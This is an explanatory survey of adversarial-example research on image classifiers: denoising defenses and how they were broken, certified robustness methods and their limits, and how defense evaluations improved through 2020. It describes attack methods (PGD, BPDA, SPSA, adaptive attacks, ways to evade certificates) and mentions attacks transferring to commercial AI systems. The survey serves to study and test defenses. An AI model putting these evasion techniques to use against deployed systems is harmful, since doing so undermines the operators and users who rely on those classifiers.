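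A second step smooths the image. A wavelet transform rewrites it as a sum of patterns of different sizes and positions, each with a coefficient X̂. The method then shrinks every coefficient by a threshold T:

$$Q(\hat X)=\mathrm{sign}(\hat X)\,\max(0,\,|\hat X|-T)$$

With a threshold of 0.1, a coefficient of 0.05 becomes zero and one of 0.30 becomes 0.20, so faint patterns disappear and strong ones remain.

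Prakash and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs it had originally classified correctly. With a majority vote over ten runs, the defense raised accuracy from 4.8% to 98.0% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, and from 14.1% to 83.7% under an iterative gradient-sign attack. The iterative attack stopped as soon as the undefended network made a mistake, so its examples were barely past the decision boundary and easy to undo. Prakash and colleagues left out PGD, which they said didn't scale well to large images.

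The other defense was the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) of Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. This was the noise-removal method that had won the NIPS 2017 contest. Liao and colleagues first trained a network to restore the original pixels. It removed much of the adversarial noise, but the classifier's layers amplified what was left until the final layers were almost as disturbed as before. They therefore trained the denoiser to restore the classifier's response instead. If x is the clean image, x̂ the denoised one and f_l the output of layer l, the loss is

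$$L=|f_l(\hat x)-f_l(x)|$$

The table compares the two denoisers on Inception v3. The "same network" attacks used examples made on Inception v3, alone or together with other networks, and the transferred attacks used examples made on Inception v4. The budget was 16 levels.

| Defense | Clean | Same network | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Denoiser trained on pixels | 75.3% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
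| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| HGD trained on logits | 76.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |

Images denoised by HGD differed more from the originals than the adversarial images did. Liao and colleagues concluded that HGD removes some of the attacker's change and also adds a helpful change.

In April 2018, Athalye and Carlini reduced the accuracy of both defenses to 0% on ImageNet with a budget of only 4/255 (*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*). HGD is an ordinary differentiable network, so they ran unmodified PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, much as Gu and Rigazio had attacked their autoencoder in 2014. The attack produced the label they had chosen every time. For pixel deflection, they used BPDA to get past the replacement of pixels. They counted this attack as successful only if the classifier gave the chosen label in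 nine runs out of ten, and it succeeded on 97% of images.

Whether this refuted HGD depends on what Liao and colleagues claimed. They wrote in their abstract that HGD makes a network more robust to both white-box and black-box attacks, but they called an attack white-box if it used the classifier's weights, even if it ignored the denoiser. They conceded in a footnote that such attacks should be called oblivious under Carlini and Wagner's definition. Prakash and colleagues were also inconsistent. They introduced their attacks as white-box because the attacker sees the classifier's weights, but in a note to their comparison with other defenses, they called the attacks black-box because the attacker is unaware of the defense.

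Athalye and Carlini replied that resistance to oblivious attacks "is not useful". They said Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker only to show that some defenses fail even against an extremely weak opponent. They added that even a black-box attacker may know that a defense is in place and lack only its parameters. Liao and colleagues had argued that real attackers rarely have white-box access, so black-box defense matters more in practice. The attack refutes the abstract's claim if "white-box" has its usual meaning, but not the narrower claim in the footnote. The NIPS contest had tested something close to that narrower claim, and the winning entry still did badly against some attacks.

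## Defenses with proofs, 2017 to 2018

While attackers were breaking one tested defense after another, several groups tried to prove that no attack within a set limit on changes to the image could succeed. A certificate for an image is a proof that no permitted change alters the network's label. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and that have a certificate. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound on true robust accuracy, which testing with attacks cannot do.

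Even on a small network, a strong attack can miss an adversarial example. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 that a small convolutional network still classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts, with a budget of 0.1. An exhaustive search found a change within the same budget that made the network classify the 8 as a 2.

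### Exact verification of a trained network

An exact verifier takes a trained network, an image and a budget, and either proves that no adversarial example exists within that budget or returns one. Most of this work concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, z). A unit is active when z is positive, and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once the active units are fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find the worst permitted input. The difficulty is the number of combinations of active and inactive units, which for 300 units is 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

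*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these combinations by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. It expresses the search for an adversarial example as such a system, using the network's weights, the range of each pixel, and the condition that a wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. Each ReLU gets two variables, one for its input and one for its output. The algorithm at first lets these variables violate the formula max(0, z), then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a particular unit active and one with it inactive, only if the repairs don't determine whether the system has a solution. If every case ends in a contradiction, there is no adversarial example.

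Katz and colleagues applied this to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Earlier tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. They proved, for instance, that the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs don't alter the networks' advice.

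The same paper proves that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so the running time of known exact methods can grow exponentially with the network's size. Image classifiers are much larger than the aircraft networks. Researchers are still extending the algorithm, for example to convolutional networks in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026).

### Interval bounds by hand

A conservative method is faster because it computes a range that is sure to contain every value a unit can take, instead of searching for the exact worst case. If the ranges are narrow enough, they prove that the label can't change, but if they are too wide, the result is inconclusive even when the network is robust.

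Suppose an image has two pixel values, x = (0.5, 0.2), and an attacker can change each by at most ε = 0.1 (an L∞ budget). The first pixel can then be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.1 to 0.3. The network scores two classes with the units ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

- The smallest value of 2x₁ − x₂ is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both are positive, so the first score lies in [0.5, 1.1].
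- The value of x₂ − x₁ lies between 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 and 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. It is always negative, so the second score is always 0.

The first class therefore wins for every permitted input, including all those that an attack would never try.

For a whole layer with weights W and biases b, it is easier to work with the center μ and the half-width r of each range:

$$\mu' = W\mu + b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

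where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The first unit above has a center of 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 and a half-width of 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, which again gives [0.5, 1.1]. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each range prepares it for the next layer.

These ranges get looser with depth because the method treats the units in a layer as if they could vary independently. Suppose a first layer uses the same two pixels to compute a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which lies in [0.5, 0.9], and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which lies in [0.1, 0.5]. If the next layer computes a − b, the interval method subtracts the highest b from the lowest a, and the lowest b from the highest a, to get [0, 0.8]. But no single image produces either pair of values. Both units are always active, so a − b equals 2x₂, and its true range is [0.2, 0.6]. The range for a + b, which equals 2x₁, is too wide for the same reason. If two more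 layers repeat these sums and differences, one of the results is 4x₁. Its true range is [1.6, 2.4], while the interval method gives [0.6, 3.6], which is nearly four times as wide.

### Training against a convex relaxation

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, used a tighter bound and made it part of training. Suppose the input ẑ of a ReLU is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. They replaced the bent line z = max(0, ẑ) with the triangle around it:

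$$z \ge 0,\qquad z \ge \hat z,\qquad z \le \frac{u\,(\hat z - l)}{u-l}$$

If ẑ lies between −0.2 and 0.6, for example, a true ReLU outputs 0 at ẑ = 0, but the relaxed version may output anything from 0 to 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.15. If l and u have the same sign, the unit is always active or always inactive and needs no relaxation. The relaxed network can therefore produce every output that the real network can, plus some others.

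All these constraints are linear, so a linear program can find the smallest possible lead of the correct class over a given wrong one. If that lead is positive for every wrong class, the image has a certificate. Unlike the interval method, a linear program accounts for how units depend on each other. In the example with a − b, where both units are always active, it finds the exact range of 0.2 to 0.6.

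Solving a large linear program for every image and every wrong class would take far too long. Every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose valid solutions all give bounds on the first, even if they aren't optimal. Wong and Kolter showed that the dual here has nearly the same form as the backward pass that computes gradients, so a single modified backward pass gives a guaranteed bound. They computed l and u the same way, one layer at a time.

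The bound is differentiable, so a network can be trained to minimize it. Mądry's group had also tried to minimize the loss on the worst permitted image, but they used PGD, which underestimates it. Wong and Kolter minimized an overestimate, so every reduction lowered the guaranteed maximum loss on the training images.

On MNIST with ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter's convolutional network had an error rate of 1.80% on clean images and 4.11% under PGD. Their method proved that no attack within the budget could raise the error rate above 5.82%, which gave a certified accuracy of 94.18%. For an ordinary network with the same architecture, the method could prove nothing. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the certified accuracy with ε = 0.01 was 58% or 59% (the paper gives both figures). Training on MNIST took about five hours and 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.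 Wong and Kolter called the method "completely infeasible" for ImageNet in that form, because it needs a separate pass for every input dimension.

### The semidefinite bound

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, worked on the same problem at the same time and started from the gradient. Let f(x) be the score of a wrong class minus that of the right one, so that an attack succeeds if it makes f positive. The gradient at the original image, which FGSM uses, can't bound f elsewhere, but the largest gradient anywhere in the permitted region can:

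$$f(x') \le f(x) + \epsilon \max_{\tilde x}\|\nabla f(\tilde x)\|_1$$

Gu and Rigazio had penalized the gradient only at the training images themselves.

For a network with one hidden layer, the maximum has a simple structure. Let W hold the first layer's weights, and let v be the difference between the two classes' weights in the second layer. Each hidden unit has a slope sᵢ between 0 and 1, and the bound allows every combination of slopes, whether or not an image could produce it:

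$$\max_{s\in[0,1]^m,\;t\in[-1,1]^d} t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\,s$$

Here t stands for the signs of the attacker's pixel changes. The expression contains products of unknowns, and maximizing it resembles the NP-hard problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups to cut as many links as possible. Raghunathan and colleagues used a well-known approximation for that problem. They replaced the products with the entries of a matrix P, and required only that P be positive semidefinite, as a matrix of actual products would be, and have no diagonal entry above 1. The result is a semidefinite program, which is convex, so a computer can find its true maximum. That maximum is never smaller than the original one, so it is a valid upper bound.

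The optimization problem depends only on the weights, so one solution for each of the 45 pairs of digits serves for every image. Computing all 45 took about eight hours. Training used a dual form that requires computing only the largest eigenvalue of a matrix.

Their network, with 500 hidden units, misclassified 4.2% of clean MNIST digits, and no attack with ε = 0.1 could raise its error above 35%. Its certified accuracy of 65% is far below Wong and Kolter's 94%, mostly because the architectures differ. Wong and Kolter also trained a network with the same architecture as this one, using their own linear-program bound. The table compares error rates at ε = 0.1.

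| Network trained on | Error under PGD | Semidefinite bound | Linear-program bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear-program bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound certified almost nothing about the network trained with the other, although PGD did not fool either network very often. The lack of a certificate is therefore weak evidence that a network is vulnerable. Raghunathan and colleagues compared this to software, where checking an arbitrary program is hard but people can write programs that are easy to check. In November 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang published a tighter relaxation in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. It handles ReLU networks of any depth and gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without it.

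They also tested a penalty on how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, an idea that Szegedy and colleagues had only sketched in 2013. The network trained with this penalty had a higher error under PGD alone than the semidefinite network could have under any attack.

### Training on interval bounds

Gowal and colleagues returned in October 2018 to the simplest bound. They ran the interval calculation through the network and built a set of worst-case scores, with the correct class at the bottom of its range and every other class at the top. If the correct class lies in [2, 5] and another in [1, 3], these scores are 2 and 3, so the image has no certificate yet and training pushes the two ranges apart. The full loss mixes the ordinary scores z with the worst-case scores ẑ:

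$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z,y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\epsilon),y)$$

Training was unstable if it began with the full budget, so it started with ε = 0 and κ = 1, which is ordinary training. Then ε slowly rose to its target while κ fell to 0.5.

The interval calculation needs only about as much computation as two passes through the network. For a small MNIST network, one round through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval bounds, 8.5 seconds with PGD and two minutes with an improved version of Wong and Kolter's method. The faster training allowed larger networks and more tuning. The table gives certified accuracies for L∞ budgets, alongside the best earlier result for a single network.

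| Dataset | Budget | Earlier best | Interval training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 96.33% | 97.77% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 80.68% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 21.78% | 32.04% |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | none | 6.13% |

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues computed the final figures with an exact solver, limited to ten minutes per image. They counted an image as vulnerable if neither the solver nor a simpler fallback finished in time. The interval bounds alone would have given 31.56% on CIFAR-10, only half a point less, so training had made a crude bound nearly exact for this network. The same training made the exact method practical on networks much larger than those for aircraft. With a smaller budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter's approach still did better.

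Proofs came with a large loss of accuracy on harder images. Mądry's PGD-trained network keeps about 44% accuracy at the same CIFAR-10 budget under the strongest standard attacks, but without a guarantee. On the reduced ImageNet, the interval-trained network classified 16% of clean images correctly, compared with 51% for an ordinary network. A PGD-trained network had 30% accuracy under PGD at 1/255, five times the interval-trained network's certified accuracy.

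### Guarantees from random noise

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced PixelDP, a defense based on differential privacy that does not require analyzing the network. Differential privacy is a method for publishing statistics about a database without revealing any one person's record. It adds enough random noise that changing one record barely changes the probabilities of the possible outputs. PixelDP treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records.

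Let A be the noisy network and A_k(x) its score, between 0 and 1, for class k. If x and x′ differ by no more than the budget, differential privacy guarantees for the average scores that

$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)] \le e^{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[A_k(x')] + \delta$$

where smaller values of γ (usually written ε) and δ mean a stronger guarantee. An attacker can therefore reduce the winning score by only so much and raise the others by only so much. Class k is sure to stay in front if

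$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)] > e^{2\gamma}\max_{i\ne k}\mathbb{E}[A_i(x)] + (1+e^{\gamma})\,\delta$$

They used γ = 1 and δ = 0.05. If the runner-up's average score is 0.05, the winner needs more than 7.39 × 0.05 + 3.72 × 0.05, or about 0.56.

The noise must be scaled to both the budget and the factor by which the layers before it can magnify a change. The layers after the noise can be arbitrarily complex, because further processing can't undo differential privacy. This allowed PixelDP to work with large networks. For ImageNet, the researchers placed a small autoencoder with a noise layer in front of a ready-made Inception v3 and briefly retrained the classifier. Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder had failed when they attacked it together with the classifier, but PixelDP's guarantee covers the autoencoder and classifier together.

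The ImageNet network had 68.3% accuracy on clean images, down from 77.5% without the defense, and a certified accuracy of 59% for L2 changes below 0.09. Within this tiny limit, an attacker can change one pixel value by 23 levels out of 255, or all 268,203 values by less than a twentieth of a level each. A network built with more noise had 40% certified accuracy for changes up to 0.2. PixelDP can't calculate the average scores exactly, so it estimates them from repeated runs, typically about 300 for a certificate, which made a prediction take 42 times as long.

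Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, kept the noise but dropped the privacy theory, which had given needlessly small budgets. Their smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the pixels and returns the label that the underlying network gives most often. If the most frequent label has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, no L2 change smaller than

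$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the result. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The case of two classes shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the network calls 90% of the noisy copies of a picture "panda". An attacker who shifts the picture also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The shift does the most damage if the other 10% all lie on its far side, behind a flat boundary at right angles to it. In that case, the panda's share after a shift of length ‖δ‖ is

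$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32 for p_A = 0.9 and 0.58 for p_A = 0.99. These probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius, because a network with exactly this flat boundary could exist. The proof assumes nothing else about the network.

The probabilities again have to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

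They trained a ResNet-50 on noisy images and tested it on 500 ImageNet photographs. The best certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5, more than five times PixelDP's radius, was 49%, and that network was 67% accurate on clean images. The best certified accuracy fell to 37% at a radius of 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. More noise allowed larger radii but lowered clean accuracy, which was 44% for the network used at 3.0. Smoothing was then the only certified defense that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. No exact method had gone beyond networks with about 100,000 activations.

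### A guarantee about the average

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, certified a different kind of robustness, against an attacker who changes the whole distribution of inputs. The change is limited by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. The attacker can change some inputs more than others. With an average limit of 0.1, for example, the attacker might move one image in ten by 1.0 and leave the other nine alone.

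The guarantee covers the expected loss over all inputs. If it limits the average cross-entropy loss to 0.1, for example, at most about 14% of inputs can be misclassified, because the correct class of a misclassified image has a probability of at most one half, which means a loss of at least 0.69. But the guarantee doesn't identify those inputs, so a user can't rely on it to decide whether to trust the label of a particular image. Wong and Kolter found it unclear how to translate the result into the usual budgets per image. Lecuyer and colleagues added that it requires smooth networks, which excludes ReLUs, and that its designers had tested it only on MNIST. In its favor, Wong and Kolter noted that under suitable assumptions it also extends to new data, while their own certificates have to be computed for each new image.

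### What an attacker can still do

If someone finds an adversarial example inside a certified region, there is an error in the proof, the software or the sampling. Attackers can still look for adversarial examples outside the region or exploit the way the defense computes its certificates.

The simplest way to evade a certificate is to make a larger change, since a certificate for 8/255 doesn't cover 9/255. Other changes are large in every norm but still look harmless. Wong and Kolter mention specially made glasses that fooled face recognition, and ordinary rotations and shifts that fooled convolutional networks.

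Certificates also weaken sharply when the attacker uses another norm. An L2 certificate of radius r covers an L∞ change only up to r/√n, where n is the number of pixel values. A color photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers L∞ changes of up to 0.0013, a third of one brightness level. Cohen's certificates at that radius therefore don't cover an attack that changes every value by one level. In Lecuyer and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, PixelDP matched Mądry's network against L2 attacks over a wide range of sizes, but an L∞ attack of 0.06 reduced PixelDP's accuracy to zero, while Mądry's network kept 22%.

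Because these certificates rely on random sampling, an attacker can also exploit their small chance of error. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, an attacker who can submit the same image 1,000 times has up to a 63% chance of getting at least one false certificate. Lecuyer and colleagues point out this risk, and also that an attacker might gain control of the source of randomness. Cohen and colleagues describe an attack that keeps their classifier from answering. The classifier abstains when the votes are too close, so an attacker can look for a change just inside the certified radius that leaves the top two classes nearly tied.

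Finally, implementation errors can make a certificate invalid. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. If rounding turns the correct class's slightly negative lead into a slightly positive one, the software issues a certificate that the theorem doesn't support.

### Whether certificates make a system secure

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness does not yet make a deployed model secure. A certificate proves that a model gives nearby inputs the same label, but not that the label is right. A classifier that gives every image the same label would get a certificate for all of them. An image that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate for its wrong label. Researchers don't run into this problem in their experiments because they know the correct label of every test image, but the operator of a deployed system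 doesn't.

They add that publishing a certificate can help an attacker by showing where not to search, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They worry more that the word "guarantee" leads people to neglect other protections, which would make certificates "security theater".

Wong and Kolter answer part of this objection in their paper. Suppose an attacker changes a correctly classified image by at most ε and obtains a wrong label. The original image is then within ε of the altered one and has a different label, so the altered image can't have a certificate of radius ε. A system that rejects every input without such a certificate will therefore reject every successful attack of this kind. The certified adversarial examples that Cullen and colleagues describe must have a certified radius smaller than the change that produced them. The argument fails if the attacker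 changes the image by more than ε or uses a different norm, and it doesn't help with images the model would have misclassified anyway.

Rejection also has a drawback, because many unaltered images lack a certificate. With a required radius of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, PixelDP certified its predictions for a little over 60% of the images, and 93.9% of those predictions were correct. That might be acceptable if a person can check the rest, but not if the system has to act on every image.

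Cullen and colleagues agree that even a partial improvement makes a model safer, but they think overconfidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. They also consider the view that certificates are a research tool for specialists, who can be expected to know the limits, and answer that other people will rely on the specialists' claims.

According to a 2025 paper, certified radii were often still too small to rule out changes that people can't see. Interval bounds and convex relaxations remained impractical for complex architectures and large images, while randomized smoothing worked with almost any network but had to run it many times per image. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes the robustness of vision models in 2026 as a practical and still largely unsolved problem. Its attacks used ordinary PGD on public models and transferred to commercial systems such as GPT-5.4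 and Claude Opus 4.6.

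## How the testing of defenses changed and what retesting found

Most defenses have no proof that they work, so the evidence for them is that certain attacks failed. From 2018 on, researchers also looked for ways to tell whether an attack failed because the defense was strong or because the attack was weak. Some questioned whether small changes to random test images were the right thing to defend against.

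### Measuring against a stand-in for the worst case

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the problem into a formula in February 2018. It compares the true adversarial risk L(θ), the average loss of a network with weights θ on the worst permitted version of each image, with L̂(θ, f), the average loss on the images that a particular attack f finds. Uesato and colleagues called the difference obscurity:

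$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta,f)=L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,f)$$

If the loss is the error rate, a network with a true robust accuracy of 10% that scores 75% under some attack has an obscurity of 65 points with respect to that attack. Using more test images brings the measured error closer to the true error in ordinary testing, but the risk measured with an attack stays too low however many images are used. A designer who keeps whichever defense scores best may therefore be selecting for obscurity.

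They proposed asking whether an attack would find adversarial examples if the network had them, which a designer can consider before running any experiment. Guo and colleagues had tested JPEG compression with examples made for the network without compression. Such an attack does not search for changes that survive compression, so its failure is weak evidence that the defended network has no adversarial examples.

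For networks without useful gradients, Uesato and colleagues adapted SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an optimization method from 1992 that needs only the network's outputs. The attack minimizes a margin J(x), the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, which is negative once the network is wrong. At each step it draws n lists vᵢ of random signs, with one +1 or −1 for every pixel value, and computes

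$$g_i=\frac{J(x_t+\delta v_i)-J(x_t-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i,\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x_t-\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i\Big)$$

where δ is the size of the trial change, α the step size, and Π the projection back into the budget. Suppose an image has two pixels and J = 3x₁ − 2x₂. Moving both pixels up changes J at a rate of 1, so the signs (1, 1) give the estimate (1, 1). The signs (1, −1) give a rate of 5 and the estimate (5, −5). The average of the two is (3, −2), the exact gradient.

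The trial changes can also be large enough for the attack to detect a difference where the derivative is zero. Three-bit rounding, for example, has a derivative of zero at a pixel value of 0.47, but with δ = 0.04 the two trial values are 0.51 and 0.43, which round to 4/7 and 3/7.

The table shows what Uesato and colleagues found when they retested five defenses. The budgets are 8 levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and 2 levels for ImageNet.

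| Defense | Dataset | Accuracy under the earlier kind of test | Accuracy under a stronger attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | 1% | Gradients averaged over the randomness |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | PGD on denoiser and classifier together |
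| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

SPSA broke only two of the four defenses that failed. Athalye and colleagues reached much the same conclusions that month with BPDA, which requires the attacker to find a differentiable approximation of the operation that obstructs the gradient. SPSA needs no such approximation, but it takes orders of magnitude more computation than a gradient attack. The attack on PixelDefend was so slow that Uesato and colleagues suspected a longer run would find more adversarial examples.

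They also tested PixelDefend's underlying idea, that adversarial images are improbable, as a detector. With a threshold that flagged 1% of clean images, the detector caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples. When they added the image's improbability to the attack's objective, the detector caught none.

For the adversarially trained network, SPSA did slightly worse than PGD and succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images, as one would expect if the network's gradients were reliable for finding adversarial examples. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), by Uesato and several others, repeated the comparison the following year. It reports that its strongest network had 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. SPSA used 8,192 samples per step for 40 steps, or hundreds of thousands of evaluations for every image.

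### The dispute over small perturbations

In all of these tests, the attacker received a random test image and could change it within a small norm bound. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that this setup corresponds to almost no real security problem. Goodfellow was a coauthor, although his own work had done much to shape the setup.

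They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

- a change that no person could detect;
- any change that preserves the content, such as a pirated boxing match that viewers can still follow;
- any input that looks unsuspicious to a person;
- any input that carries a required payload, such as spam or working malware;
- anything at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone.

Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real case of an attacker who had to make undetectable changes. Video pirates, for example, crop the video or film a television screen to evade detection. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which needs no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Gilmer and colleagues also said that norms are a poor measure of what people notice.

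They recommended considering a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Any classifier that makes errors is vulnerable to it, and a defense that lowers clean accuracy, as Mądry's does on CIFAR-10, makes the attack easier.

In a separate passage, Goodfellow disagreed with his coauthors on this point. He argued that an attacker cares less about how many errors a model makes than about whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared with other models. FGSM examples are a tiny part of the input space, yet an attacker can produce one whenever needed. He suggested choosing a defense by estimating how often attackers will appear. By one such calculation, adversarial logit pairing was worth the loss of accuracy on clean inputs if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Such a calculation depends on measuring robustness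 accurately, and this one relied on a ten-step attack. A longer attack by Engstrom and colleagues in the same month removed nearly all of the released network's robustness.

Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry's MNIST network to show how narrow its protection was. They changed only background pixels, some distance from the digit's strokes, which left every digit readable but reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. They also drew a line at a random angle across each digit, and typically needed six tries to cause an error. Both changes far exceed the L∞ budget of 0.3, so neither refutes Mądry's claim, but that claim is of little use to someone who needs a classifier to read any legible digit.

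The argument for keeping the game is that it allows measurement, because the correct label is still known after a small enough change. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 this had not happened, because the best defenses trained directly on the norm-bounded metric and did not generalize to other kinds of change. Carlini and colleagues accepted much of the criticism in 2019 but still called the toy problem a useful exercise. They added that, even without an attacker, studying it helps estimate how a system behaves in the worst case and measure one way in which machine vision still falls far short of human vision. Gilmer's objection applies mainly to papers that promise security, not to these other uses.

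### A checklist for testing defenses

The 2019 guidelines brought together people from both sides, including Carlini and Athalye, who had broken many defenses, and Papernot, Mądry and Kurakin, who had proposed some. Every item on their checklist is there because they knew of a broken defense whose flaw it would have revealed. Several items extend the warning signs from the ICLR 2018 retest into routine experiments:

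- Double the number of attack steps. If more images fail, the attack had not finished.
- Plot accuracy against the budget until it reaches zero. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into plain gray, so a network that still beats random guessing there has defeated only the attack.
- Run at least one attack without gradients, and one that sees only the final label. Both should do worse than a gradient attack on nearly every image.
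- Remove the protective parts of the defense and attack what is left. If the attack still fails, something else is blocking it.
- Try any newly invented attack on a model already known to be weak.

They also recommended combining attacks image by image. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 4 out of ten and another succeeds on images 4 to 7. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both reduces it to 30%.

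Attacks that don't use gradients can also give misleading results. They did badly against randomized models, so their failure against such a model doesn't show that it is robust. Carlini and colleagues warned readers not to follow the list mechanically, because a worthless defense might pass every item, and Mądry's defense, one of the strongest, did not satisfy them all.

They also urged designers to publish their code and trained networks. For the ICLR 2018 retest, Athalye's group had spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing defenses, only one retested earlier proposals.

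### Thirteen defenses in 2020

Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defenses whose designers had tried an adaptive attack rose from near zero in the 2017 study of detectors to one third in the 2018 retest, and to nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how many defenses fail in general. It does show that the label "adaptive" had become a poor guide to the quality of an evaluation. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without asking what needed to change for their own defense. In most cases, the new attacks reduced accuracy to that of a comparable network without the defense. Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to all the designers, and everyone who replied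 agreed that the attacks worked.

The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. One common fault was a loss function that didn't match the attacker's goal. Even cross-entropy can have this fault. Suppose one candidate image gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each, while a second gives the correct class 0.45 and one other class 0.55. The first image has the higher loss, 0.92 compared with 0.80, but only the second is misclassified. An attack that maximizes this loss perfectly would choose the first image and fail.

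Other faults came from the defense's structure. One defense, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers meant the resulting jumps to destroy the gradient, so a gradient attack is obviously unsuited to testing it. To attack several detectors, Tramèr and colleagues took a clean image of another class and altered the input until an inner layer responded to both in the same way. A detector that accepts the clean image is then likely to accept the altered one.

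Tramèr and colleagues often found that combining a defense with adversarial training worked less well than adversarial training alone, though many papers had claimed that the two strengthened each other. If the defense hinders the attack used in training, the network learns from poor adversarial examples, as happened with thermometer encoding.

They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses.

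### AutoAttack and the limits of a fixed test

A standard test can still remove careless errors. In March 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to tune. It runs four attacks in sequence and counts an image as safe only if it survives all of them:

1. PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that shrinks automatically when progress stalls.
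2. The same method with a different loss, aimed at several wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, much as DeepFool does.
4. Square Attack, which uses only the network's scores. It changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help.

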